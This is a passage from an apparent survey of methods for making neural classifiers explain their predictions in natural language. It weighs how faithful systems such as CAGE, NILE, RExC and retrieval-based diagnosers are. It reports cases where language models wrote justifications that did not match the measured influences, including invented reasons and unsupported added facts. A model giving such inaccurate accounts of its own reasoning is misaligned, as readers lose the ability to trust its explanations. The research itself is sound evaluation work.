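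The comparison did not isolate the effect of order. About half of the 30-point difference in explanations came from attention, which gives a generator access to individual words, and the version that predicted first didn't have it. The researchers also selected that version for the accuracy of its labels alone, and the other two for how well they predicted the wording of gold explanations.

In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) repeated the comparison with stronger networks that had already learned from large amounts of text. Explaining first gave 86.22% correct labels, and predicting first gave 91.49%. Among the correctly labeled pairs they checked, five judges accepted an average of 92% of the explanations from the first design and 90% from the second. The advantage in explanation quality had shrunk to two points, and the loss in accuracy had grown to five. The judges and the grading differed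 from those of 2018, so the figures can be compared safely only within each study. The results suggest that the poor explanations of 2018 were due more to a weak text generator than to the order.

### CAGE: an explanation as an extra input

Rajani and colleagues gave the classifier both the question and an explanation. Their system, CAGE, generated the explanation with an early GPT model trained on the explanations in CoS-E. This model received the question and its answer options, followed by "commonsense says", and completed the text. A second language model, BERT, then read the question and the explanation with each option in turn and chose an answer.

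CAGE raised accuracy on the development questions from 63.8% to 72.6% on the first version of CommonsenseQA, which had three options per question. The explanations didn't help on the harder version with five options, where CAGE scored 55.7% on the test questions, slightly below the 56.7% of BERT without explanations.

The explanations did influence BERT's answers. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote the explanations for 50 questions to be misleading, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. But BERT's answers could also contradict them. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, the generated explanation was "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens." The right answer was "dresser drawers", but BERT chose something else. The explanation did not account for BERT's answer, even though it came first and was part of the input.

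CAGE could also generate the explanation after the prediction, by giving GPT the question, the options and the answer, followed by "because". These explanations were often identical or nearly identical to the ones written without the answer. For a question about where to put food for a long hike, one version described a backpack as a place to store food and supplies, and the other described it as used to carry them. People who saw only the explanation could guess the answer 42% of the time with either version. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the answer is the explainer's only connection to the classifier, so if the explainer doesn't use the answer, its text has nothing to do with the prediction.

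One remedy is to make the explainer depend on the label. To do this, *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) adds a term to the training loss that rewards the explainer for being as uncertain as possible about every word of the explanation when the label is hidden. The explainer then can't write a confident text without the label. However, the label doesn't show how the classifier reached it, so the explainer may only get better at justifying whatever label it receives.

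### Is explaining first faithful by construction?

The phrase "faithful by construction" comes from work on selected parts of the input. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) take importance scores from a trained model, train an extractor to pick out the important words, and then train a separate classifier that receives only the extracted text. They argue that the extracts are faithful explanations however complex the classifier is, because it has no other input.

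The final classifier can't have used a word it never received. But the extractor read the whole input, so like the selectors of 2016 it may have encoded the label in the words it passed on. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation and add that the usual definition of faithfulness doesn't exclude it, since the classifier does use the information.

Sentences leave even more room for this than selections do, because the style of an explanation can reveal its label. For example, "Just because…" strongly suggests the label "neutral". Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the gold explanation alone, without the sentence pair, and it was right 96.83% of the time.

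They also gave an example in which an explanation's content alone doesn't determine the label. "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". A network given only this explanation has to assign both pairs the same label, so it gets at least one wrong. The generator can prevent this error by writing, for the second pair, that a woman's presence in the park rules out there being nobody there. But to choose wording that indicates a contradiction, the generator must already have identified the pair, in some form, as a contradiction.

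Kumar and Talukdar argue that explaining first resembles explaining afterwards, because the generator has to infer the correct label before it can write an explanation of it, and the second network only has to recognize the label from the style. This doesn't prove that any particular generator works that way. It might arrive at the fact about women first and the label second, but the design doesn't guarantee that order.

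Wiegreffe and colleagues tested a different assumption behind the design, that an explanation contains enough to determine the label. They trained one T5 model to predict labels from gold explanations alone, and another to predict them from gold explanations together with the input. For the commonsense questions, both models received the answer options. The researchers also tested the explanation-only model on generated explanations.

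| Dataset | Gold explanation alone | Gold explanation and input | Explanation generated before the label, alone | Explanation generated jointly with the label, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67% | 98.72% | 89.11% | 90.52% |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 84.84% | 90.42% | 53.47% | 62.00% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 68.63% | 80.84% | 45.45% | 53.15% |

Adding the input raised accuracy by only 1.05 points on e-SNLI, but by 5.58 and 12.21 points on the two versions of CoS-E. The explanation alone was therefore not enough for many commonsense questions. The gain on e-SNLI was probably small largely because workers were instructed to write explanations that made sense on their own.

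One question in CoS-E asks what feeling people can get from knitting, and the options are "relaxation", "your" and "arthritis". The recorded explanation is that you are focusing on a repetitive task. This supports "relaxation" when read with the question, but "arthritis" would be a sensible guess if the question were missing.

These results are a good reason not to predict from the explanation alone, but they don't make the design less faithful. If a network is given an explanation about a repetitive task and answers "arthritis", the explanation caused the wrong answer. Giving the network the question as well could prevent such errors, but then the prediction no longer has to depend on the explanation. CAGE did this, so BERT could answer without using the sentence about the dresser drawer.

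### NILE: one explanation for every label

Kumar and Talukdar tried to keep the input in view and still make the explanation matter. Their system, NILE, has three text generators, each trained only on gold explanations for one label. For the bicycle pair, they might produce these candidates:

- Entailment: "A bicycle race requires bikes."
- Contradiction: "People cannot ride bikes while they are competing."
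- Neutral: "Not every race is a bicycle race."

A second network scores each candidate explanation together with the premise and hypothesis, and the label with the highest score becomes the prediction. The generators don't need the correct label as input, because each one produces an explanation for its own label. The explanations for wrong labels will often be false, and one version of NILE uses this. If the entailment generator produces "A dog is a cat", the absurdity counts as evidence for contradiction.

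The best versions of NILE labeled about 91% of SNLI pairs correctly, less than a point below the system that predicted first. Accuracy fell to between 84% and 88% when the scoring network received only the candidate explanations. The gap between NILE and the system that predicted first was larger on MultiNLI, a collection of pairs from other kinds of text that none of the systems had trained on. NILE labeled 73% of those pairs correctly, compared with 79% for predicting first and 56% for explaining first.

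Kumar and Talukdar then checked whether NILE's labels depended on its explanations. They removed the explanations, removed the sentence pair, or replaced each candidate explanation with a random one for the same label from another pair. The table shows two versions of NILE that score each candidate separately.

| Version | Nothing changed | Explanations removed | Sentence pair removed | Explanations swapped |
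|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 91.6% | 33.8% | 69.4% | 88.1% |
| Extra training on mismatched explanations | 91.3% | 33.8% | 46.1% | 35.3% |

Removing the explanations reduces both versions to guessing, but the design guarantees this, since the scoring network then gets the same input three times. Swapping the explanations for unrelated ones is a much more informative test. The basic version still got 88.1% right, so the content of its explanations hardly mattered. It had presumably learned to recognize an entailment explanation by its style and then to determine from the pair alone whether it was an entailment.

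In the extra training, Kumar and Talukdar taught the network to score an explanation written for the pair higher than random explanations with the same label. Accuracy after the swap then fell to 35.3%, as it should if the network needs the right explanation. The basic version did better from explanations alone, so relying on the sufficiency test would have meant choosing the wrong version.

The drop to 35.3% is strong evidence that the label depends on a match between the explanation and the pair, but weaker evidence that it depends on the explanation's argument. A random explanation usually mentions different people and objects, so the network could reject it because it shares no words with the pair. Replacing "A bicycle race requires bikes" with "A bicycle race needs a helmet" would be a harder test. Kumar and Talukdar accept that their training leaves room for other biases, and see NILE's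 main advantage as making such biases easy to test for and fix.

### One network for both

Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that joint models were better for commonsense questions and natural language inference. A joint model uses one network to write both the label and the explanation, so it needs half as many parameters as two networks of the same size. In their tests, it predicted labels more accurately than the system that explained first, and its explanations pointed more clearly to the right answer. The advantage in explanations is qualified, because an explanation that leaks the label would also do well in that comparison.

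Training a model to both predict and explain can also improve its performance on each task. In *e-CARE* (2022), a collection of questions about causes and effects, a GPT-2 model trained to choose answers and explain them did better at each task than a model trained on that task alone.

*Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (2020) treats explanations from joint models as intrinsic to the model, and therefore as more closely associated with its reasoning. This inference is shaky because sharing a network lets the explanation draw on whatever produced the label, but nothing in the training requires it to. The training rewards the right label and wording close to a gold explanation, which a person wrote without knowing anything about the network.

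Wiegreffe and colleagues saw this problem too, but their tests with noise and word importance could show only that T5's labels and explanations were associated.

### Starting from a measurement

A researcher can measure what influenced a prediction and have a text generator put the result into words, instead of assuming that the generator has access to the reasons for the prediction. Such a measurement, called an attribution, assigns each part of the input or network a share of the responsibility for the output.

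Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, did this for a network that sorts photographs into the classes of ImageNet, a large image collection. Their method needs no gold explanations and doesn't change the classifier.

1. Trace the score of the predicted class back through the network and pick the ten neurons that contributed most.
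2. Describe each neuron in a phrase. An existing tool finds the training images that activate the neuron most strongly and writes a caption for what they have in common.
3. Divide the image into nine areas and record where each neuron was strongly active.
4. Give GPT-4 this list and ask for a readable text.

For a photograph labeled "lakeside", the result mentions water in the lower half of the picture, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, and walkways at the bottom. Few people would cite volcanoes as a reason to call a scene a lakeside, and an explainer trained on gold explanations would probably have left them out.

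In one test of the method, people read an explanation and then covered either the parts of the image it mentioned or everything else. In another, they used the explanation to choose up to five neurons from a list, and the researchers switched those neurons off. The table shows the share of predictions that changed. The first comparison system captions images, and the second answers questions about images and explains its answers.

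| Explanations from | Mentioned parts covered (higher is better) | Everything else covered (lower is better) | Chosen neurons switched off (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning system | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| NLX-GPT | 60% | 84% | 19% |
| Influential neurons | 88% | 66% | 66% |

The neuron test somewhat favors the new method. GPT-4 had written the explanations from the same neuron descriptions that appeared in the list, so readers only had to match phrases. The tests on images don't have that problem, although longer explanations may have given people more of the image to cover. The results are good evidence that the explanations identify things the classifier responded to. People also found them more convincing than the other explanations, rating them 3.07 out of 5 against 2.08 and 2.25. But when people covered everything in the image that the explanation left out, two-thirds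 of the predictions changed, so the explanations were far from complete.

In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) first train a model only to predict labels and use its attention weights to find the words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases that mattered most to its predictions. They connect these words in a graph and add a layer to a T5 or BART model that passes information along the connections. This second model learns to produce both the label and the explanation.

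They evaluated it with the insertion test, using random adjectives. The table compares ordinary training with the best kind of graph for each case. The share of inputs whose label changed is calculated from the other two columns.

| Model and dataset | Inputs where the label changed | Of these, word left out | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 on e-SNLI, ordinary | 37% | 47.7% | 17.7% |
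| T5 on e-SNLI, graph | 30% | 33.3% | 10.1% |
| BART on ComVE, ordinary | 77% | 91.1% | 70.5% |
| BART on ComVE, graph | 66% | 87.9% | 58.3% |

Yuan and colleagues give the drop from 70.5% to 58.3%, a 12.18-point improvement, as their best result. Most of the improvement came from labels changing less often. When an inserted word did change the label, the explanation still omitted that word in 88% of cases. A model whose predictions are less affected by irrelevant adjectives is a better classifier, but its explanations aren't necessarily more faithful. The improvement on e-SNLI is more convincing because explanations omitted influential words in a third of cases instead of nearly half.

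Another weakness is that the highlights come from the first model, while the explanation accompanies a label from the second. The second model receives the highlights and may well use them, but its label could also depend on other factors.

### What the wording step adds and loses

Even when a measurement is perfect, the text generator that puts it into words can add or omit information. Wojciechowski and colleagues asked people to compare GPT-4's texts with the lists it had received. They found unsupported information in 8% of the texts and omissions in 44%. The omissions are partly deliberate, because the instructions asked for a readable summary, but a reader can't tell whether an unmentioned neuron was unimportant or just awkward to describe.

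Some additions look like helpful background knowledge. The explanation for a picture of a coral reef mentions similar color patterns, "which are common in coral reef environments". The list given to GPT-4 contained only the class, the descriptions of the neurons and their positions in the image, so GPT-4 evidently added the general fact about reefs itself. The fact is true and makes the explanation more convincing, but it isn't based on anything measured in the classifier.

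A language model that writes an explanation can also describe what it expects instead of what was measured. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines texts that language models wrote from SHAP values, which measure how far each feature pushed a prediction up or down. Some of the smaller models named the feature they expected to matter most instead of the one that did. In one comparison, the expected feature was the most important one for 57% of men and 38% of women. The texts tended to name it for both groups, so they identified the top feature correctly for 90% of men but 65% of women.

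The same study also found that some models invented reasons. In a third of the cases from a dataset on student performance, the three most influential features all pushed toward passing. Two Mistral models described such features as risks to justify an unfavorable prediction. The differences between social groups did not appear with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, so better models evidently make fewer of these mistakes.

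Readers still tend to prefer the text. In *NEURON* (2026), clinical explanations written from SHAP values scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human judgment, against 0.56 for the values themselves. The features mentioned in the explanations accounted for 94% of the total influence. In *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, Pourghasem (2025) found that users preferred a language model's descriptions of sensor data to fixed templates. But the model at first invented details based on its general knowledge of such sensors, and Pourghasem had to revise the instructions again to address this. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), credit-risk explanations failed even a minimal check against the attributions. The paper concludes that a wrong text is worse than a wrong table because people prefer to read the text.

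These errors are at least easy to look for, because the text can be compared with the measurement. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the finished text, and the system compares them with the SHAP table. If the table lists income as the strongest reason for refusing a loan and the text puts age first, the system reports an error. It can't check a general claim such as "people with low incomes are more likely to default", because the table has no entry for it, so background knowledge is the part of the explanation most likely to go unchecked.

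### Prompted language models

Asking a language model for an answer and then for its reasons follows the first design in the table, with one network both predicting and explaining. The model has an advantage over the separate explainers of CAGE because it can draw on the internal activity left over from producing the answer, as well as on the answer itself. But it doesn't have to use that activity, and can instead write the kind of justification that its training text contains for similar answers.

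In a chain of thought, the explanation comes before the answer, but the model still has the question as input and can answer directly from it. Siegel and colleagues compared both orders and found that explaining first did not make explanations more faithful. They suggest that the models may not have needed to reason in advance to do these tasks. If so, the models may have worked out the answer before writing the explanation, even when the explanation came first.

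Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, propose that a model first write a short record of its reasoning, then use that record to produce the answer and the explanation separately. It produces each without access to the other, so it can't fit the explanation to the answer. To test this, they trained five language models to imitate simple classifiers whose correct reasoning they knew.

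One of these was an invented procedure for approving mortgages. One applicant's record was "1,0,0,0,1". The first four digits mean that the loan-to-value ratio was above its limit and that income, age and the debt-to-income ratio were not above theirs. The last digit is the decision to issue the mortgage. The explanation puts this into sentences and includes the limits, such as 79% for the loan-to-value ratio.

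A harder test used a decision tree with seven steps. The ranges cover the five models.

| Training | Correct answers | Explanations that reached the correct class | Answer and explanation agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a shared record | 45–52% | 97.5–99.5% | 43.5–50.5% |
| With a shared record | 71.5–87.5% | 71.5–87.5% | 99.5–100% |

Without the record, the models explained the tree almost perfectly but answered at random. Their explanations described how to reach the correct class, which was unrelated to how the models had chosen their answers. With the record, the explanations contained more mistakes about the tree, but the answers contained the same mistakes, so the explanations were clearly better at showing why the models answered as they did.

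Cahlik and colleagues also flipped decisions in the record of one model, Llama 3 8B, and almost all the changes carried over into both the answer and the explanation. Both therefore depend on the record, but perhaps on different parts of it. The last digit already gives the class, so the model could copy its answer from there and its reasons from the earlier digits. Flipping an early digit while keeping the last one fixed would help show whether those reasons affected the answer.

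The mortgage record also omits the limits. The digit 1 means only that a ratio exceeded some limit, so the model has to recall the 79% limit from its training when it writes the explanation. It could recall the wrong number and still agree with the answer every time.

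## Building explanations from background knowledge

Background facts such as the mortgage limit are easier to check when a system gets them from a source outside its weights. People can read, correct or delete the facts in that source. But these facts help explain a prediction only if the classifier uses them, and some systems give them only to the explainer.

### Knowledge added after the answer

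The explainer in *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (2020) used background knowledge to build its explanations. One of its tasks, visual commonsense reasoning (VCR), has multiple-choice questions about film scenes. In one scene, a man at a restaurant table points at another man. The question is why he is pointing, and the answer is that he is telling the waitress who ordered the pancakes. The recorded explanation is that she is delivering food and doesn't know whose order is whose. Writing that explanation requires some knowledge of how restaurants work, as well as a description of the picture.

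The explainer was GPT-2, which can't process images. It received the question and the correct answer as text, and the researchers added information about the image from other models. One model detected the objects, and another identified the main activity and who was taking part. A third, VisualCOMET, inferred what had probably happened before, what would happen next and what the people intended.

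Without any information about the image, GPT-2's explanations for VCR won 53% of the judges' votes. Adding object labels raised this to 55%, activities to 57% and VisualCOMET's inferences to 61%. Explanations written by people won 87%. The inferences also reduced the share of votes that an explanation mentioned something unrelated to the image, from 39% to 30%.

On another task, explaining why an image entails a sentence, the same inferences lowered the acceptance rate of GPT-2's explanations from 47% to 29%. The researchers suspected that the gold explanations, which came from e-SNLI, were the cause. The crowd workers who wrote them had read a caption instead of looking at the image. One of them, for example, explained that a dog was playing by citing "jumping", a word from the caption that GPT-2 never received.

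All of these ratings concern plausibility. GPT-2 always received the correct answer, so it was not explaining a model's prediction. A different inference from VisualCOMET, such as that the man wanted the bill, might have changed the explanation but could not have changed the answer. The researchers warn that a separate explainer can persuade users that a model is reliable when it isn't, and they recommend developing explanations within the system that makes the prediction.

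### RExC on the bicycle race

In 2022, Majumder and colleagues put the facts on the path to the label. Their system, RExC, handles the bicycle pair in five steps.

1. Select parts of the input. A network reads both sentences and gives each word a weight between 0 and 1, using the nearly binary variables described earlier. It keeps "men", "people", "bicycle race" and "riding bikes".
2. Query a knowledge model. Each unbroken phrase, such as "bicycle race", goes to COMET, a language model that generates everyday facts about a phrase. The results include that a bicycle race requires bikes and that it needs a helmet.
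3. Select facts. Another set of weights, which depends on the premise and hypothesis as well as the facts, keeps "A bicycle race requires bikes" and "Men are people".
4. Write the explanation. A text generator receives the chosen facts and the two sentences, and writes "Competing in a bicycle race requires men riding bikes."
5. Predict the label. One final layer combines the generator's internal representation of the explanation with a representation of the two sentences, and outputs a probability for each label.

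For images, RExC selects regions of the picture as well as words, and it retrieves facts from VisualCOMET. In one scene, the correct answer is that one person is guarding another. To reach that answer, RExC has to select the weapon the first person is holding and retrieve the fact that weapons are used for protection.

RExC processes the facts as lists of numbers and turns them into words only to show them to a reader. The paper's examples list only facts with a weight above 0.8, so a fact with a weight of 0.5 might influence the explanation without being listed.

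### What the training rewards

Majumder and colleagues trained every part of RExC together except the knowledge model, which they kept frozen. Updating it too improved results only minimally and took more computing power. Freezing it also prevents it from learning to encode the label in the wording of its facts, though the selectors can still reveal the label through what they select.

The training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

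L₁ = −E₁ + λ₀ Σ wᵢ + λ₁ Σ |wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁|

L₂ = −E₂ + μ Σ fⱼ

total = α L₁ + (1 − α) L₂

Here wᵢ is the weight of word i and fⱼ is the weight of fact j. E₁ and E₂ are lower bounds on the log-probability that RExC gives to the correct label and the gold explanation. Training estimates these bounds from sampled selections. E₁ covers the whole chain of steps, and E₂ only those from the choice of facts onward. The penalties on words are the same as in the beer reviews, and the penalty on facts discourages RExC from keeping all of them. Majumder and colleagues set λ₀ and λ₁ to 1, μ to 0.9 and α to 0.4.

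With these settings, fully keeping the fact about helmets adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the total. To offset this, the fact has to raise both bounds by about 0.54, making the correct label and gold explanation roughly 1.7 times as likely. It might well do so for the hypothesis "The men have helmets on", but is unlikely to for "People are riding bikes".

No term in these formulas depends on whether a fact is true. The formulas also don't distinguish facts that help RExC predict the label from facts that only help it generate the gold explanation. For example, RExC could select "A bicycle race requires bikes" only because it makes the word "requires" easier to predict.

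### Better explanations, slightly better labels

Majumder and colleagues had people rate 250 explanations of correct predictions for each system and task, using the four-point scale from *e-ViL*. The scores are out of 100.

| Task | Best earlier system | RExC without selection and knowledge | RExC with retrieved facts | Chosen facts shown as the explanation | Full RExC | Gold explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
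| ComVE | 67.7 | 66.6 | 62.2 | 65.8 | 87.3 | 91.6 |
| e-SNLI | 85.3 | 82.9 | 87.6 | 88.3 | 94.9 | 98.1 |
| CoS-E | 73.0 | 65.9 | 79.3 | 83.4 | 87.4 | 84.8 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 75.6 | 75.5 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 81.8 | 90.6 |
| VCR | 75.1 | 75.1 | 78.4 | 78.9 | 80.9 | 95.8 |

The most informative comparison is between the full system and the version without selection and knowledge, because they are otherwise identical. Their scores differ by 12 points on e-SNLI and about 21 on ComVE and CoS-E. One ComVE item shows what the facts contribute. The task is to decide which sentence defies common sense, "Coffee stimulates people" or "Coffee depresses people". The earlier system produced "Coffee does not depress people", which only negates the wrong sentence. RExC selected the facts that coffee contains caffeine and is a stimulant, and combined them into an explanation.

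On CoS-E, RExC even scored higher than the gold explanations. This is less surprising given that most of the gold explanations add no background knowledge.

Selecting which words to give COMET mattered more than selecting among the facts it generated. On e-SNLI, removing only the fact selector lowered the score from 94.9 to 92.8, while removing only the word selector lowered it to 83.4. The pattern was the same on ComVE and CoS-E. COMET presumably generates far more useful facts about "bicycle race" than about everything in the two sentences.

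On most tasks, adding selection and knowledge improved accuracy much less than it improved the ratings. Accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on e-SNLI, although the explanations there became much more convincing. It rose by 1.2 points on ComVE, 1.4 on e-SNLI-VE and 2.8 on CoS-E. VCR was the exception, with a gain of 9.7 points.

True facts can also make a doubtful answer look better. When asked where a wild bird usually lives, RExC chose "sky" over options such as "countryside". Its facts were that a wild bird is free and that a bird flies in the sky, and its explanation was "A wild bird flies in free sky." Both facts are acceptable, but they don't show that a wild bird lives in the sky.

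### Facts without a written explanation

Majumder and colleagues also tested a version that shows the chosen facts as the explanation. They removed the text generator and trained the rest of the system on labels alone. On four of the five tasks, people rated its facts above the explanations of the best earlier systems, even though those systems had been trained on complete sets of gold explanations.

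Despite its lower scores, this version is interesting for grounding because it keeps a fact only if the fact helps predict the label. The higher-rated full system can also keep a fact just because people tend to mention it. Adding the chosen facts to the full system's written explanation raised the score on e-SNLI a little further, to 95.6, but judges often found the combination too long.

### Generated or retrieved facts

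COMET generates facts instead of looking them up, so it always returns something, including false claims such as "A race requires riding bikes". Majumder and colleagues tested looking facts up in a fixed collection, replacing COMET with ConceptNet for text and with a similar collection for images. On e-SNLI, the search found no fact for 23% of the pairs, and the rating fell from 94.9 to 87.6. Accuracy barely changed, at 92.7% compared with 92.9%.

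On ComVE, explanations with retrieved facts scored 62.2, worse than the 66.6 for explanations without them. A poorly matched fact can evidently make the text generator produce a worse explanation. Jang and colleagues also often got irrelevant facts from ConceptNet when they tried to repair contradictions.

These results favor generated facts, but plausibility ratings don't measure the main advantage of retrieval, which is that people can trace a fact to its source. A person can find an incorrect ConceptNet entry and fix it for every later prediction, but COMET generates facts from its weights, so there is no entry to correct.

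### Did the chosen facts decide the label?

RExC passed both tests that Wiegreffe and colleagues had designed for T5. Majumder and colleagues also ran the noise test on the chosen facts instead of the input, and found that labels and explanations became unstable at the same noise levels. They didn't retrain the system for this test, so the result is some evidence that the labels depend on the numerical representations of the facts. But it has the same weakness as T5's result, because heavy noise can degrade everything at once.

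The researchers then extended comprehensiveness and sufficiency from selected words to selected facts. For facts, both measures are differences in accuracy instead of probability, and they retrained the model after each change. These are the results for e-SNLI.

| Change | Chosen facts | Random facts |
|---|---|---|
| Facts removed (comprehensiveness, higher is better) | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Only these facts kept (sufficiency, lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.51 |

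On the other four tasks, the chosen facts scored 0.27 to 0.56 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.09 to 0.14 for random facts. Majumder and colleagues describe the comprehensiveness as solid.

The figure of 0.49 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, though. Taken literally, it means that removing the chosen facts lowered accuracy on e-SNLI from 92.9% to about 44%, not far above guessing. Yet the version of RExC without selection and knowledge got 92.2%. Removing random facts lowered accuracy by 14 points, 20 times as much as doing without knowledge. A model retrained with access to both sentences should recover most of the lost accuracy, so the retrained models may have lacked something besides the facts, perhaps the sentences themselves. Majumder and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

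The sufficiency score is suspiciously high. It implies that a model can get about 84% of the labels right from the chosen facts alone, but those facts shouldn't be enough to determine the label. For example, the facts chosen for the bicycle pair would be just as relevant if the hypothesis were "Nobody is riding a bike", but the label would then be "contradiction". The model has probably learned to infer the label from *which* facts the selector chose, because the selector had access to both sentences.

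Retraining makes both scores harder to interpret. A model trained on the chosen facts will learn to use any information they contain about the label, whether or not the original model used it. The scores therefore measure what information the facts contain, while an explanation is supposed to describe what the original model did with that information.

Like CAGE, RExC uses the input to predict the label, so it can make the prediction without the facts, by matching "bicycle" with "bikes". Even if the prediction did depend on the fact that bicycle races require bikes, that fact may have come from BART, the language model RExC builds on, which was pretrained on large amounts of text. RExC's 92.2% accuracy without COMET shows that predicting the labels required little outside knowledge.

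A more direct test would edit one fact without changing the trained system. If RExC still predicted "entailment" after "A bicycle race requires bikes" was changed to "A bicycle race requires horses", the label would not depend on the fact shown.

### From trained pipelines to retrieved documents

Builders have largely replaced systems like RExC with retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of text for passages relevant to the input and adds them to a language model's prompt. That single model then writes both the label and the explanation. This method needs no gold explanations and no frozen model of everyday facts, and it works with any collection of text. Majumder and colleagues suggested legal and medical knowledge as next steps, and both are now common applications.

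Having a passage in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model uses it well. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) traced how information from retrieved passages moved through Llama 3 8B as it answered questions. They compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three question sets. When the model answered incorrectly, the influence of the passages ran through shorter chains of steps and was concentrated on fewer words than when it answered correctly. The researchers interpret this as the model matching the surface of the text without properly integrating the question. They studied open questions rather than classification, but a classifier with retrieved passages could fail in the same way.

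The test for RExC therefore also applies to the newer systems, and researchers can check what happens to each system's label when they remove or change the knowledge.

In *LLaVA Needs More Knowledge*, Hamza, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) explain findings in chest X-rays with facts from a knowledge graph, a collection of terms linked by named relations. They took the facts from radiology reports in forms such as "opacity, suggestive of, pneumonia", which leave out details about the patient. In their system, KG-LLaVA, a classifier turns the X-ray into a list of numbers and uses the list to mark each of ten conditions as negative, uncertain or positive. The system then retrieves the facts whose numerical representations are most similar to the X-ray's, and a language model uses these facts to write the explanation.

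The retrieved facts improved the explanations on a benchmark of X-ray reports. But the classifier computes its labels from the image alone, so changing the facts could not alter a label. If someone deleted every link between opacity and pneumonia, the system would still report pneumonia but would have to explain it differently. Although the system has newer parts, it uses background knowledge only to explain the label, as in the example of the man with the pancakes.

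### A diagnosis from retrieved cases

*End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents Deep-DxSearch, a system in which retrieved knowledge can affect the label. The system takes a description of a patient and predicts the most likely disease. It can look up a disease in more than 16,000 profiles based on clinical guidelines, find similar patients among more than 150,000 records, or search about 27 million medical documents. After each result, it either searches again or gives a diagnosis.

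Zheng and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the quality of its search as well as for its final diagnosis. This made the model 13.7 points more accurate than rewarding the diagnosis alone.

| System | Correct first diagnosis, common diseases | Correct first diagnosis, rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.8% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.0% | 34.0% |
| Deep-DxSearch | 42.2% | 52.5% |

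GPT-4o with access to the same collection reached 24.0% on common diseases, only about 5 points more than without it. So the documents alone account for little of Deep-DxSearch's lead, and training accounts for more. However, that training used thousands of patient cases, and the model could also have learned from them to diagnose without searching.

In a test with 150 real cases, physicians' accuracy rose from 45.6% to 69.1% with help from Deep-DxSearch. Clinicians also preferred its record of sources to the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. These sources are very useful in practice because a doctor can open the guideline the system cites and check whether it fits the patient.

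But these comparisons average over many patients, so they don't show whether a particular diagnosis depended on the guideline cited for it. The model might have recognized the disease from the symptoms and then searched for a source that supported the diagnosis. Hiding the cited guideline and running the case again would help distinguish these two possibilities.

### Fact-checking with altered evidence

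Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, changed the evidence. They gave seven language models claims to label as supported or refuted. Each model first judged every claim several times without evidence. The researchers called a model confident about a claim if its verdict was always the same.

The models then judged the claims again, this time with evidence. The researchers gave each model correct evidence for the claims it had misjudged and altered evidence for the claims it had judged correctly. GPT-4o had altered the evidence by either replacing key names and other entities or reversing the meaning. The table shows four of the models. Both columns on altered evidence show shares of all claims.

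| Model | Right without evidence | Still right with altered evidence | Confident errors fixed by correct evidence | Uncertain errors fixed by correct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% | 45% | 41% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 33% | 44% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 45% | 30% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61% | 19% | 31% | 40% |

Altering the evidence often changes the verdict. It overturned about half of Qwen3-32B's correct verdicts and more than two-thirds of Llama 3 8B's. Correct evidence fixed only 25% to 44% of confident errors across all seven models.

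How often a model accepts correct evidence can depend heavily on the kind of claim. When Llama 3 8B had been confidently wrong, it accepted correct evidence in 95% of cases for news from after its training, compared with 31% for the older claims. Phi-4, another of the seven models, accepted it less often for news (24%) than for older claims (43%).

Sun and colleagues examined verdicts, not explanations, but their results limit what an explanation can establish by citing evidence. Qwen3-32B got 88% of the verdicts right with no evidence. When it labels one of those claims "refuted" and cites a report that refutes it, the citation may be accurate even though the model would have given the same verdict without the report. Either the report or the model's background knowledge could support the verdict, and we can only tell how much the report mattered by changing the evidence.

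### Trials of a SIM card

A model that relies heavily on retrieved evidence can leave out the background knowledge that a sensible explanation needs. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 203 questions about medical treatments, each with reports of one or more clinical trials. For each question, the model had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment than with the comparison, or answer "uncertain".

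The researchers then replaced the name of the treatment throughout the question and the reports but left the results unchanged. The new name was a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an ordinary object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas.

With the reports in the prompt, the models mostly gave the same labels as before. Even when the instructions encouraged skepticism, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose by more than 0.13 on average. Without the reports, the models answered "uncertain" more often, so they had some relevant knowledge but did not use it when the prompt included evidence. The results differed little between nonsense words and poisons.

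These labels are based on the reported results. The question also begins "Given these studies", so summarizing the results without judging them is a reasonable literal response. But a reader of the explanation would probably assume the model had also considered whether the treatment made sense.

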